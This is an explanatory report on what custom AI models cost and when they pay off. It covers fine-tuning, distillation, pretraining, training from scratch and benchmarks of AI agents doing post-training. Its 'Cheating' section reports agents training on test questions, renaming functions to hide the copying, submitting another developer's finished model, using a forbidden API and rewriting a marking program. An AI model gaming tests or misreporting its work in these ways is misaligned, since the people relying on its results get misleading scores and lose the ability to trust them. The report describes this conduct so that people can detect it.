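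The obstacle is memory, because a common set-up needs about 16 bytes for each parameter it trains, to hold the parameter itself, the direction in which to adjust it and a record of earlier adjustments. Training 9 billion parameters therefore takes 144 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80. In practice an engineer would rent a machine with eight chips at about $24 an hour, and might spend $50 to $100 getting the program to work. Training all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 45,000 gigabytes, or 560 H100 chips, which cost $1,680 an hour to rent. Few firms employ anyone who can keep that many chips working together.

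Full fine-tuning takes more effort than LoRA and probably adds little benefit when the set of examples is small. It makes more sense for a firm with a very large set of examples and a team that already trains models.

### Reinforcement learning on one's own tasks

When a firm can recognise a good result but has few examples of how to reach one, it can use reinforcement learning. On Tinker, `sample` produces attempts, the customer's own code scores them, and `forward_backward` and `optim_step` make higher-scoring attempts more likely. This trains the same small LoRA addition as before, but costs more because the model writes every attempt.

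Suppose the bank runs 100 rounds, each with 64 disputes and 8 attempts per dispute, for a total of 51,200 attempts. If each dispute takes 500 tokens to describe and each attempt is 2,000 tokens, the model reads 26 million tokens, writes 102 million and trains on 128 million. The table compares this with the earlier job of training on examples.

| Base model | Parameters | Used per token | 5,000 examples, three times each | Reinforcement learning |
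|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | $11 | $206 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | $22 | $278 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $23 | $302 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $62 | $1,116 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | $480 | $6,810 |

Customizing the smaller models costs at most a few hundred dollars, but only if the first run works. Attempts with long reasoning could easily be five times as long and cost almost five times as much.

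Writing the scoring program is the harder part. The bank could score each decision by whether it matches the one its staff reached, but if staff granted refunds in 90% of past disputes, a model that always granted a refund would score 90%. An experienced engineer would check for this imbalance and correct it by balancing the cases, whereas a beginner might see the high score and deploy the model.

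Better base models can reduce the number of training rounds needed. 智东西 reports that on a task built from companies' public earnings calls, Inkling 2 Small took 75 rounds to match its predecessor's result after 200. Tinker also charges less per token for the newer model, so if the rounds were of similar size, the same result cost about a third as much or less. The two models came out less than four months apart.

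### Distillation from a larger model

A firm without examples can have a large model write them and then train a small model on them, which is called distillation. If Kimi K3.1 Pro answers 5,000 questions on Tinker, reading 700 tokens and writing 2,000 for each, the answers cost $271. Training Qwen3.5-9B on them adds about $22, or somewhat more if the examples include the large model's reasoning. The total is far less than $10,000 for an expert's time, and the same short program will do the training.

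But the small model also copies the large one's mistakes. It will seldom beat the large model with good instructions, so distillation alone usually fails the test, even when it produces a useful, cheaper substitute. The small model can do better if the firm can identify and discard the wrong answers, but that brings back the cost of checking.

Developers of closed models also generally forbid customers from training competing models on their output. Some competitors have done it anyway on a large scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

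### Continued pretraining

A firm that wants a model to learn a whole field can continue pretraining it on the firm's own documents, which usually adjusts all the model's parameters. Firms mix in general text so that the model doesn't lose what it learned earlier, then do the usual post-training.

The compute for further training an existing model can be cheap. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, continued training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on billions of tokens about cybersecurity. If it used 5 billion tokens, the compute would have cost about $540 by Denain and Wu's formula, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour.

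In a much larger effort, Thomson Reuters trained an open-weight Qwen model on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, estimated that the two-year project cost about $40 million, including people and infrastructure. Compute for the final training run cost less than $450,000, or about 1% of that total.

Around 30 scientists and engineers did the core work, and the company could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and several trillion tokens of its own content. Few firms have comparable staff and data, so cheaper chips would hardly help most others do the same.

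Managed services remove some of the engineering. Reddit used Amazon's Nova Forge, which launched at $100,000 a year and provides partly trained models and the machines to continue training them. Companies also repeat the work as better base models come out. C3 AI, whose project was much smaller than Thomson Reuters', has done so for five generations of base models.

### Training from scratch

Training a model from scratch means paying for everything that other custom models get from an existing model. The cost can range from less than a restaurant meal for two to more than a skyscraper, depending on how good the model has to be.

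Andrej Karpathy's nanochat is at the cheap end. It is a small public program that takes a hobbyist through every stage, from splitting text into tokens to chatting with the finished model. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, reported spending about three hours and $73 to train a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI had spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By March, nanochat's training run took two hours and cost $48, according to Karpathy's *nanochat* page. Karpathy compares using the result to talking to a kindergartener. A patient amateur can run the program, but the model would be much less capable than any current general model.

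Arcee AI, an American company with about 30 employees, trained a far more capable model, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. Before starting on it, the company had mostly fine-tuned other developers' models for customers and had trained only one small model of its own. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes two smaller models that Arcee trained first as practice, each on 512 chips for a month or more. The main run processed 17 trillion tokens on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in 33 days.

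According to Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter and podcast, Arcee said the whole effort cost $20 million, including salaries, data, storage and four models made over six months. The main run took about 1.6 million chip-hours. If each B300 chip rented for $4 an hour, that run would have cost about $6.5 million, roughly a third of the total.

Much of the rest went to work that fine-tuning customers never see. A partner company, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of training text, mostly by rewriting web pages in other forms, such as questions and answers. Early runs were unstable, and the new chips had intermittent faults. The team set an alarm to go off if three minutes passed without a completed training step.

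Mint reports that Trinity Large still trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on many leading tests, and that its developer bet much of its remaining cash on the project. The result was impressive for a small team, but it took specialist partners and a bigger budget than almost any firm that only wants a better chatbot could afford.

Thinking Machines Lab trained a bigger model from scratch in 2026. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the model's size as 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion used per token, and its training text as 45 trillion tokens. Denain and Wu's formula and their ranges for utilisation and prices suggest that the training run cost between $13 million and $62 million.

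| Project | Operations | Cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, March 2026 | 4 × 10^19 | $48 | Chips for one run |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | $20 million | Four models, with salaries and data |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25 | $13–62 million (estimate) | Chips for one run |
| A frontier model | around 10^26 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Chips and energy for one run |

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive training run so far cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. An older Epoch AI study that included the cost of research staff found that staff made up 29% to 49% of a frontier model's development cost, and energy 2% to 6%.

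Final training runs are also a small share of all research and development compute. Denain and Wu put the share at 12% for the Chinese company Z.ai, 23% for MiniMax, and about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024. Someone who copied a finished recipe could avoid much of the other spending.

### Why a fixed level gets cheaper and the frontier need not

The cost of reaching a given level of performance is the number of operations required multiplied by the price of each one. Better methods and data reduce the number of operations, and better chips reduce the price of each. Training GPT-2 took 32 chips for 168 hours, or 5,376 chip-hours, at $8 each. In January 2026, nanochat performed slightly better than GPT-2 after 24 chip-hours of training at $3 each. The number of chip-hours fell about 220-fold, because of faster chips as well as better methods, and the price of each fell 2.7-fold.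 Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that the total cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

The decline continued. Between February and March 2026, changing the training text cut nanochat's training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, without requiring a new chip.

The cost of a frontier model doesn't have to fall, because the frontier moves as methods improve. A developer can use better methods to build the same model for less or a better one for the same money, and competition favours the better one. The largest budget has risen tenfold since GPT-4, roughly doubling every year. The table starts both kinds of model at $300 million in 2026 and continues the two trends.

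| Year | Cost of matching the 2026 frontier | Cost of that year's frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $300 million | $300 million |
| 2027 | $120 million | $600 million |
| 2028 | $48 million | $1.2 billion |
| 2029 | $19 million | $2.4 billion |
| 2030 | $7.7 million | $4.8 billion |

The second column uses nanochat's rate, which comes from a very small model. Estimates of how fast compute requirements fall differ so much that the 2030 figure could be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more. Budgets might also stop doubling if lenders lose patience. But the gap between the columns would keep growing as long as methods improved and the leading companies kept spending at least as much as before.

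Anyone who trained a 2026-level model in 2030 would have to compare it with that year's general models, so a falling price for old capabilities doesn't by itself make the test easier to pass. The lower price helps most when the need is fixed, as with a chatbot that only has to answer the same kinds of questions every year. If developers keep releasing open weights, the bank could also benefit by fine-tuning a much better base model, without spending $7.7 million.

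## How much of the training AI agents can do themselves

A small fine-tuning job on Tinker costs about $22, and a bank may already have the examples it needs. But it usually lacks someone who knows how to train a model. According to Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab*, Tinker makes fine-tuning more accessible, though customers still need to know a lot about machine learning.

AI agents might supply that knowledge. Training a model mostly consists of writing programs, running them and reading the results, which agents already do well. If an agent can also choose a method and notice when a run has failed, the user only has to describe the custom model they want.

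This argument works only if the technical work is the one part that takes skill. Researchers have tested how well agents do that work, and the results improved quickly in 2026. There is much less evidence on whether a user can get the right model just by describing it.

### Ten hours with one chip

*POSTTRAINBENCH* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) measured how well agents can do post-training without help. An agent receives a base model (one with no post-training), a test, one H100 chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on that test as far as it can. It can use the internet but gets no starter code, training data or suggested method.

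The four base models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and pairing each with each of the seven tests makes 28 jobs. Two tests cover mathematics: GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and the much harder AIME. HumanEval involves writing short Python functions, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The others cover creative writing, health advice and function calling, which means writing a correct command for another program. Agents may not train on the test questions, alter the program that marks the answers or hand in a different model.

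These limits are close to those for a trivially easy custom model, which are a day and a few hundred dollars. Renting the chip for ten hours costs up to $30. In one job that Rank and colleagues describe in detail, the agent's use of Claude added $4.62.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 was given the task of improving Google's Gemma-3-4B on the coding test HumanEval. It prepared about 203,000 coding examples and wrote a filter to remove any that matched the test. Its first training run timed out after nearly six hours. With four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. The trained model then failed to load, so the agent worked out which file was missing and downloaded it. A final run on 30,000 examples raised the score from 0% to 37.3%. The agent didn't estimate the length of the first run before starting it, as an experienced engineer would have, but it did fix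 a loading error that might have stopped a beginner.

### The results in March

The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models before training. The versions that Alibaba, Google and Hugging Face had post-trained themselves averaged 51.1%. The average is weighted:

weight ∝ 1 ÷ (makers' score − base model's score)

A test counts for more if the makers' own post-training added little to the score. That post-training added 27.5 points on AIME and 83.5 on function calling, so AIME counts about three times as much as function calling.

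Much of the early improvement came from teaching the models to answer in the right form. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because it often didn't produce a usable answer. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the four base models' average to 18.1%.

The models Opus 4.6 trained beat the prompted base models by about five points overall. That whole lead came from function calling, where they scored 75.9% and the prompted base models scored 1.7%. The prompted models did better on four of the other six tests, so in March an amateur who wrote a good prompt could have matched the best agent on most kinds of task.

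The makers' versions are a harder and more relevant standard, since anyone can download them for free. Rank and colleagues highlight three jobs in which an agent beat them. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. For SmolLM3-3B, the agent's version scored 91% and Hugging Face's scored 84%. On GPQA, the agent's version of Gemma-3-4B scored 33% and Google's scored 31%.

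Google trained Gemma to do many things, while the agent trained it for one test and could ignore any damage to its other abilities. That makes the comparison unfair to Google, but it is still relevant to a firm that wants a model for one job.

The gap between 23.2% and 51.1% also reflects computing time as well as skill, since makers spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training and the agent had ten. A better test of skill would give human engineers the same chip and ten hours. The rules also require the agent to start from the base model. A bank could start from the maker's finished version and train it further, which would make its job easier in this respect.

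### Cheating

Rank and colleagues had an AI judge inspect the code and data from each run. When it found cheating, they replaced the run's score with the base model's. In an audit of the agents they added later, the judge raised 23 flags for training on test material across five agents.

Opus 4.6 received 12 of those flags in 84 runs. Eight were for HumanEval, which it attempted only 12 times, so penalties probably explain much of its poor score on that test. It several times copied test questions into a file of supposedly new examples, and once it renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to detect. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. After its own training attempts failed, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished version of Qwen3-1.7B and acknowledged this in a code comment.

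Some violations look more like lapses. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early in one job that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to write training data, then did so more than four hours later. By then, the instruction was probably no longer in the text it could read. The same agent repeatedly trained on the function-calling questions, which are stored on Hugging Face under the label "train". Its 89% with Gemma should come from a run that the judge passed, because a penalised run would have scored close to zero. But Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can miss violations.

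Earlier versions of the experiment had simpler instructions, and one agent rewrote the marking program to inflate its score. Clearer rules and the judge dealt with the most obvious cases of cheating. Someone who asks an agent for a custom model at work would have neither safeguard unless they knew to set them up, and could mistake a model that has seen the test for a good one. For example, a custom model might correctly answer 70% of new questions and all the questions it saw in training. If a third of the test questions leaked into its training data, it would score 80%. A bank whose general model scores 75% would then switch to the custom model, even though it does worse on new questions.

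The bank can prevent this by keeping a few hundred conversations out of the agent's reach and using them only once, after training. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, though the bank has to know that it matters.

### Scores later in 2026

Agents improved partly because people wrote down how experts work. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, June 2026) found that good programming agents still trained models badly. For instance, they put examples into the wrong format, and long jobs required them to keep track of many versions of a model. AutoTrainess gives the agent written procedures for preparing data, a fixed training program, a standard way to test each version and a log of what it has tried.

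With GPT-5.4, these procedures raised the average from 23.2% to 26.9%. The change ranged from a gain of almost nine points for Qwen3-1.7B to a loss of one point for Gemma-3-4B. Record-keeping mattered as much as testing. When Yu and colleagues removed the log and the planning procedure, the score on Qwen3-4B fell from 32.6% to 24.1%, below the 26.7% the agent got with no procedures.

Experts had to write these procedures, but only once, and every later user can benefit from them without understanding them. This supports the claim that agents will remove the skill barrier.

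*TrainExplorer* (November 2026) addresses two other problems with agents. They tend to stick with the first training method they think of, and they often change several things at once, so they can't tell which change helped. TrainExplorer draws methods from a library of more than 300 research papers and changes one part of the process at a time. With Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code, a general programming harness.

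General agents had also improved without special procedures. In the public results that *TrainExplorer* uses for comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with an average of 36.2% over the same four base models, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 32.9%.

| Test | Examples in the prompt, no training | Opus 4.6 (March) | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Makers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5% | 5% | 8% | 11% | 29% |
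| Creative writing | 7% | 8% | 26% | 35% | 70% |
| Function calling | 2% | 76% | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| GPQA | 23% | 26% | 30% | 32% | 36% |
| GSM8K | 45% | 41% | 69% | 78% | 87% |
| Health advice | 19% | 19% | 27% | 31% | 43% |
| HumanEval | 32% | 25% | 64% | 59% | 71% |
| Weighted average | 18% | 23% | 36% | 39% | 51% |

GPT-5.6 Sol beats the prompted base models on every test, so its lead over them no longer depends on function calling. In March the best agent had closed 36% of the gap in scores between the base models and the makers' versions. GPT-5.6 Sol closed 66% and TrainExplorer 72%. But the agents' average score still beats the makers' only on function calling. On the other six tests, a user would on average get better results by downloading the finished model.

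Results for a single base model show the same progress. Qwen3-1.7B scored 6.7% before training, 16.9% after training by GPT-5.4 alone, 25.7% with AutoTrainess and 37.8% with TrainExplorer. Alibaba's own version scores 49.4%. Better procedures don't explain all of the gain from AutoTrainess to TrainExplorer. AutoTrainess ran on an H20, a chip with about a seventh of the H100's peak speed, and GLM-5.2 may be a better trainer than GPT-5.4.

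TrainExplorer's scores are probably also a little too high, because it submits the version that scored best in evaluation during the ten hours. Suppose an agent makes 20 versions that would each get 10% of AIME-style problems right in the long run. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the luckiest version will typically get six right, or 20%. TrainExplorer runs the chosen version three more times and reports the average. This corrects for luck in the model's answers, but not for a version that happens to suit those 30 problems. Again, questions the agent has never used would give a fairer result.

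### A forecasting model for $426

Thinking Machines Lab has a commercial interest in agents that can train models, since they could bring its Tinker service customers who can't do the training themselves. The company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that the model scored 31.9% on a later version of PostTrainBench, behind GLM-5.3-Flash at 36.8%. 智东西 describes in detail the company's demonstration of Inkling 2 Small doing an entire fine-tuning job by itself.

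Proximal, an American company that produces AI training data, set the task. Inkling 2 Small had to train Qwen3.5-4B to forecast series of numbers such as weather readings and visits to Wikipedia pages. It had up to 12 hours and $500 of Tinker time, and finished in 4 hours 17 minutes for $426.

Inkling 2 Small began by writing its own test and preparing examples. It then found that all eight forecasts it was drawing for each case used the same random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The eight would probably have been identical, so it corrected the setting. Next it compared training on examples with reinforcement learning, which made the forecasts overconfident and less accurate. It dropped reinforcement learning, added more recent data and went back to training on examples. On August and September data that it had kept out of training, the finished model's error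 was about 15% lower than the original's.

The agents in March had rarely made that kind of comparison. They all trained their models mainly on examples, and only the agents that ran on Claude models tried reinforcement learning. Much of what an experienced engineer contributes is abandoning a method when the evidence is against it.

It was still one job, and the company chose to publish it. The 15% improvement is measured against Qwen3.5-4B before training, which is a weak baseline. It doesn't show whether the trained model beats a large general model or ordinary forecasting software, which a user would want to know. The job cost $426, which is near the top of what "a few hundred dollars" can mean but cheap compared with a few days of an engineer's time.

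In an earlier demonstration in July, Thinking Machines Lab had its first Inkling model fine-tune itself. This took about 27 minutes, after which the model switched to the improved version.

### Describing the model and checking it

All these jobs came with a goal that a program could measure. PostTrainBench also forbids human interaction (Epoch AI, *PostTrainBench*), so an agent can't ask what the user meant. Even if agents reached 51%, that wouldn't show they could turn a manager's description into the right model.

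Suppose a bank manager asks an AI agent for a model that settles disputed payments the way the bank does. The agent finds thousands of past disputes and trains a model whose decisions match the records 85% of the time. If two experienced employees would also agree on 85% of disputes, the model may be about as consistent as the staff, but if they would agree on 98%, it is making many mistakes. The manager may also dislike some of the old decisions. Somebody at the bank, however good the agent is at training, has to decide whether 85% is good enough and which past decisions the model should copy.

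An agent could make this easier. It could look for pairs of similar disputes that staff decided differently, show the manager 20 of them and ask which decision was right. There is no obvious reason current models couldn't do this, but PostTrainBench doesn't measure it. The nearest evidence is discouraging. Models have done less well in jobs that involve working out what a client wants, and agents fell short when given open-ended research questions.

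An agent that has to improve a model's Python can also find hundreds of thousands of examples online, whereas the bank's disputes are in its own systems. The bank would have to decide what the agent may see and check that nothing private was left in the data.

Agents may help more with checking. An AI judge could mark the bank's 1,000 test answers much faster than a person. PostTrainBench already uses one, GPT-5-mini, for creative writing and health advice. The bank would have to check that the judge applies the bank's standards, for example by marking 100 of the same answers itself, which would take under two hours at a minute each. If the judge's marks match the bank's on 90 of them, the judge would probably match the bank on between 84% and 96% of all answers. That is accurate enough to detect a large improvement, but a gap of two or three points between models could come from the judge's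 mistakes. The judge's marks are also less reliable if the agent used the same judge to score the model during training, because the model may have learned to give answers that the judge marks higher than the bank would.

An agent that can fine-tune a small model such as Qwen3.5-4B can also start the same job on a larger one such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Tinker coordinates the extra chips and uses the same commands for models of any size. Each failed attempt would cost far more, though, so the cost of the trial and error that agents rely on would soon exceed a budget of a few hundred dollars.

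By late 2026, agents could do most of the technical work of fine-tuning a small model when the goal was narrow and a program could score the results. A user who wants to sort complaints into fixed categories and has a few thousand labelled examples may need little more than an agent and a set of complaints, hidden from the agent, to test the model on. For a model that handles disputed payments, the bank's staff would still have to decide what counts as a good answer.

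## When a custom model is worth having

Training a custom model can be cheap and easy and still be a waste of money. The owner could have written good instructions for a general model instead of paying to host, check and eventually replace a custom one. Custom models will become common only if many of them repay those costs.

### The break-even volume

A custom model can save money by giving cheaper answers or by making fewer mistakes. Either way the owner gains a little on each request, so the number of requests matters a great deal. The model breaks even when the monthly number of requests reaches

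N = (U/T + H) ÷ (s + wΔ)

U is the one-off cost of data, checking and training, T is the number of months before the model needs replacing, and H is the monthly cost of hosting. s is the saving per request in running costs, w is the cost of a wrong answer, and Δ is how much less often the custom model is wrong.

Suppose a bank's staff have to write 5,000 examples for a chatbot. Writing them costs $10,000, marking the test answers about $700, ten training runs $220 and a week of an engineer's time $4,000, so U is about $15,000. Hosting the model on one rented chip costs $2,200 a month. If the model lasts a year, it has to be worth 15,000/12 + 2,200 = $3,450 a month. A question costs 4 cents with GPT-6 Astra, while an extra question on the bank's own chip costs almost nothing until the chip is fully busy. A wrong answer takes an employee three minutes to correct, which costs $2 at $40 an hour.

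| Custom model compared with the general one | Gain per question | Questions a month to break even |
|---|---|---|
| As accurate as GPT-6 Astra, lasts a year | 4 cents | 86,000 |
| As accurate as GPT-6 Astra, lasts six months | 4 cents | 118,000 |
| As accurate as the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, lasts a year | 1.6 cents | 216,000 |
| Wrong 5 points less often than GPT-6 Astra, lasts a year | 14 cents | 25,000 |
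| Wrong 2 points more often than GPT-6 Astra, lasts a year | nothing | never |

In this example, accuracy matters much more than the price of an answer. If the custom model is wrong just two percentage points more often, the extra mistakes cost as much as the cheaper answers save, and the project never recovers its cost, however many questions the model answers.

The example also shows why not everyone would train a model, even if training were easy. Someone who asks GPT-6 Astra 1,000 questions a month spends $40. At that volume, a custom model could hardly pay for itself unless its owner already had the training examples and a computer that could run it.

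Chenyu Zhao, a co-founder of Fireworks AI, which tunes and hosts open-weight models, puts the threshold at 10,000 to 100,000 users. At that point a product's monthly AI bill can reach $10,000 to $100,000, Inc. Russia reports. Zhao has a commercial interest in companies switching, but those bills are well above the $3,450 in the example. AT&T is far past that threshold. It processes 45 billion tokens a day and runs about 40% of its AI work on open models, some tuned on its own data, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026). If those models handled 40% of the tokens and saved $1 per million, AT&T would save $18,000 a day.

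T is the easiest part of the formula to forget. *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* (tianpan.co, 2026) compares a tuned model to a private copy of a program that other people keep changing, which is cheap to make but expensive to keep up to date. Customers of general models also have to switch when a model is retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for the original GPT-5, 16 months after its release. But those customers only have to test and adjust their instructions, whereas the owner of a custom model has to train and check a new one.

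### Bridgewater's investors

The hedge fund Bridgewater has published one of the clearest cases of a custom model beating the best general ones. Its researchers wanted a model to decide which documents were worth an investor's time. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes six tasks, including deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor, whether a central bank document signals a change in interest rates, and where an email's boilerplate begins.

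Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. With a basic prompt, versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50%. Instructions written by Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s, and automatic methods of improving the prompt didn't raise it further. The best general model reached 78.2%, just below the 80% that investors wanted before relying on a system. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies that model as GPT-5.5. Bridgewater's tuned version of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B scored 84.7%, making 30% fewer mistakes than the best general model at about one-fourteenth of the cost per task.

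Much of the work went into correcting the training data. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and many were wrong. Paying investors to check every document would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a model on the flawed labels and had it label the same documents again. Investors then checked only those where the model and the original label disagreed.

Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and the model gives a different label for 2,500 documents, including 1,600 of the mislabelled ones. By checking only those 2,500 documents, investors can cut the share of wrong labels from 20% to 4%. But if the original labellers always made the same mistake, the model would probably learn to make it too, and no investor would check those documents.

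Good labels were not enough either. Standard reinforcement learning raised Qwen from 44.8% to 73.5%, which was still worse than a general model with good instructions. Bridgewater beat the general models only after changing how it mixed the six tasks, how it calculated each adjustment and how it kept the model from drifting too far during training. Leaving out any one of these changes lowered the score to below 75%. A beginner using the same data and the standard method would have been better off with a general model.

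The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that Bridgewater and Thinking Machines Lab ran the comparison themselves and have an interest in the result. Bridgewater trained the model on Tinker. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the documents and judgements are private. The figures are still useful because Bridgewater tested on documents it had kept out of training and made a serious attempt to write good instructions for the general models.

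### What the next general model can learn

A common objection to custom models is that the next general model will do the job better. BloombergGPT is the usual example. Bloomberg, the financial data company, announced the 50-billion-parameter model in March 2023, having trained it from scratch on text that was about half financial. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 did better than BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks they compared. On questions that required calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT got 43% right and GPT-4 got more than two-thirds right.

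Those tasks came from public tests and mostly required reading and arithmetic, which are general skills. Bloomberg had trained a fairly small model from scratch, so its budget limited how good the model's arithmetic could be. A firm that tunes an open-weight model today starts with general skills that another developer has paid for. Outsiders also couldn't test the model on Bloomberg's private work, so the comparison provided little evidence of how well it did there.

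By 2024, many in the legal world also believed that general models had beaten specialist ones, according to Artificial Lawyer's *TR's Safe Sign Deal* (2024). OpenAI gave much the same reason for closing its fine-tuning service, telling developers in an email that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, so fewer uses require training (Sawers, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, 2026). A firm that had fine-tuned GPT-4o just to make it answer in the house format probably no longer needs to.

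Private knowledge is different, because a developer can't train a model on text it doesn't have. Bridgewater's results suggest that general models were learning its investors' judgement slowly, if at all. GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2, though it cost 43% more. Bridgewater's 6.5-point lead would last more than three years if general models gained two points a year on these tasks, but only about eight months if they gained ten. Bridgewater would have to test each new model to find out which rate is closer.

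A firm can also write down its private knowledge and give it to a general model, which weakens the distinction. C3 AI's programming system is private, yet adding agents and tools to retrieval raised general models' pass rate on the company's tests from 11% to about 60% without any training. The main difficulty was therefore using the information rather than having it, and better general models will probably use it more effectively. The remaining drawback was slow responses, which matter to a programmer who asks dozens of questions a day. Lorica reports that C3 AI now uses its own model, Narwhal, for documentation, customer support and coding in its system, while customers of its wider platform can choose other models.

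Custom models can also beat general ones at skills with many public examples, at least for a while. One such skill is text-to-SQL, which means turning a question in ordinary language into a database query. *Putting Task Expertise into RL to Achieves State-of-the-Art on Text-to-SQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bridgewater and university researchers tuned Kimi K2.6 for this task. They found mistakes in more than half of the supposedly correct queries they sampled from a popular training set. Training on a corrected version brought Kimi to 88.6%, when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s. A better way of scoring its answers during training raised Kimi to 91.4%, at 3.5 cents a query.

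When the model answered each question 16 times and took the majority result, it scored 93.0%. Zhu and colleagues call this human-level, but the human score comes from the original test, where more than half of the items contained errors, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Each query cost 56 cents, or 12% to 15% of what the two general models cost, which implies they cost about $3.70 to $4.70 a query. If experts had spent half an hour on each of 2,500 training examples at $100 an hour, their work would have cost $125,000, and the savings would have repaid that after about 40,000 queries.

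The researchers published the corrected data and their code, so developers of general models can train on them too, but those developers can't train on Bridgewater's private judgements about news articles. A custom model can lose its lead in a public skill within one release of a general model. If the lead comes from private judgement, it lasts until general models can infer that judgement from instructions and examples.

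### Thomson Reuters

Thomson Reuters has plenty of private material, but its early LoRA fine-tuning made its models worse outside the chosen tasks, a problem researchers call forgetting. The weights that help a model read contracts also help it with other work. If the training examples are all contracts, the training score doesn't penalize changes that make the model worse at that other work.

*How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) cites research finding that the ability to follow instructions suffers most. A lawyer would notice this quickly. A model may know more about indemnities than before and still be less useful, because it ignores the requested format or includes a jurisdiction the lawyer had excluded.

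In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe the company's later, much larger effort. They started from Qwen3.5-397B, which its developer had already trained to reason and follow instructions. They mixed general material into the training and repeatedly tested a range of abilities to catch any that were getting worse. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
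|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 86.1 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| All tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

The company's model largely kept the skills it had before the training, except in coding. Chen and colleagues say the training was worth up to seven months of progress by the leading developers. About half of the overall gain comes from two of the 24 tests, political neutrality and handling long documents, so seven months is an overestimate for most kinds of work.

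GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, came out in June 2026, two months before Thomson entered production. It scored within half a point of Thomson on both law and tax without any of Thomson Reuters' training. On these tests, a firm that had waited for a better open model would have got nearly the same result without paying to train its own.

Thomson did better when it could use the company's databases. In blind comparisons on legal questions, experts preferred its answers 57% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol's 33% of the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol could search only the web, so the comparison tested the databases as much as the training. Thomson Reuters could give a general model the same access.

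The company has other reasons to own a model, including control over the model's price and when it changes. It also uses Thomson for work that would suit a custom model under the break-even formula. Lorica reports that Thomson handles 5% to 10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large collections of contracts. Claude, GPT, Gemini and some smaller models do the rest. Spread over three years, the project's $40 million cost comes to $1.1 million a month before hosting, though the company can reuse most of the software, data and tests for the next version.

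### How many firms train models

Published figures mostly count firms that use open-weight models. They are a poor guide to how many firms train them, because a firm can run an open model without changing it. A 2026 report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that 73% of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57% had adopted open ones, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. The percentages overlap because many firms use both.

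Use of open models has risen quickly in some places. Infostart reports that at Vercel, which routes software developers' requests to many models, open models' share of tokens rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. The increase looks much smaller in spending, because open models are cheap and firms often use them for bulk work. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the expense platform Ramp, called the growth in business spending on them "marginal but meaningful" in IT Brew's *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. A senior engineer at the consultancy PwC told IT Brew that clients asked about open models constantly but were not yet using them at scale.

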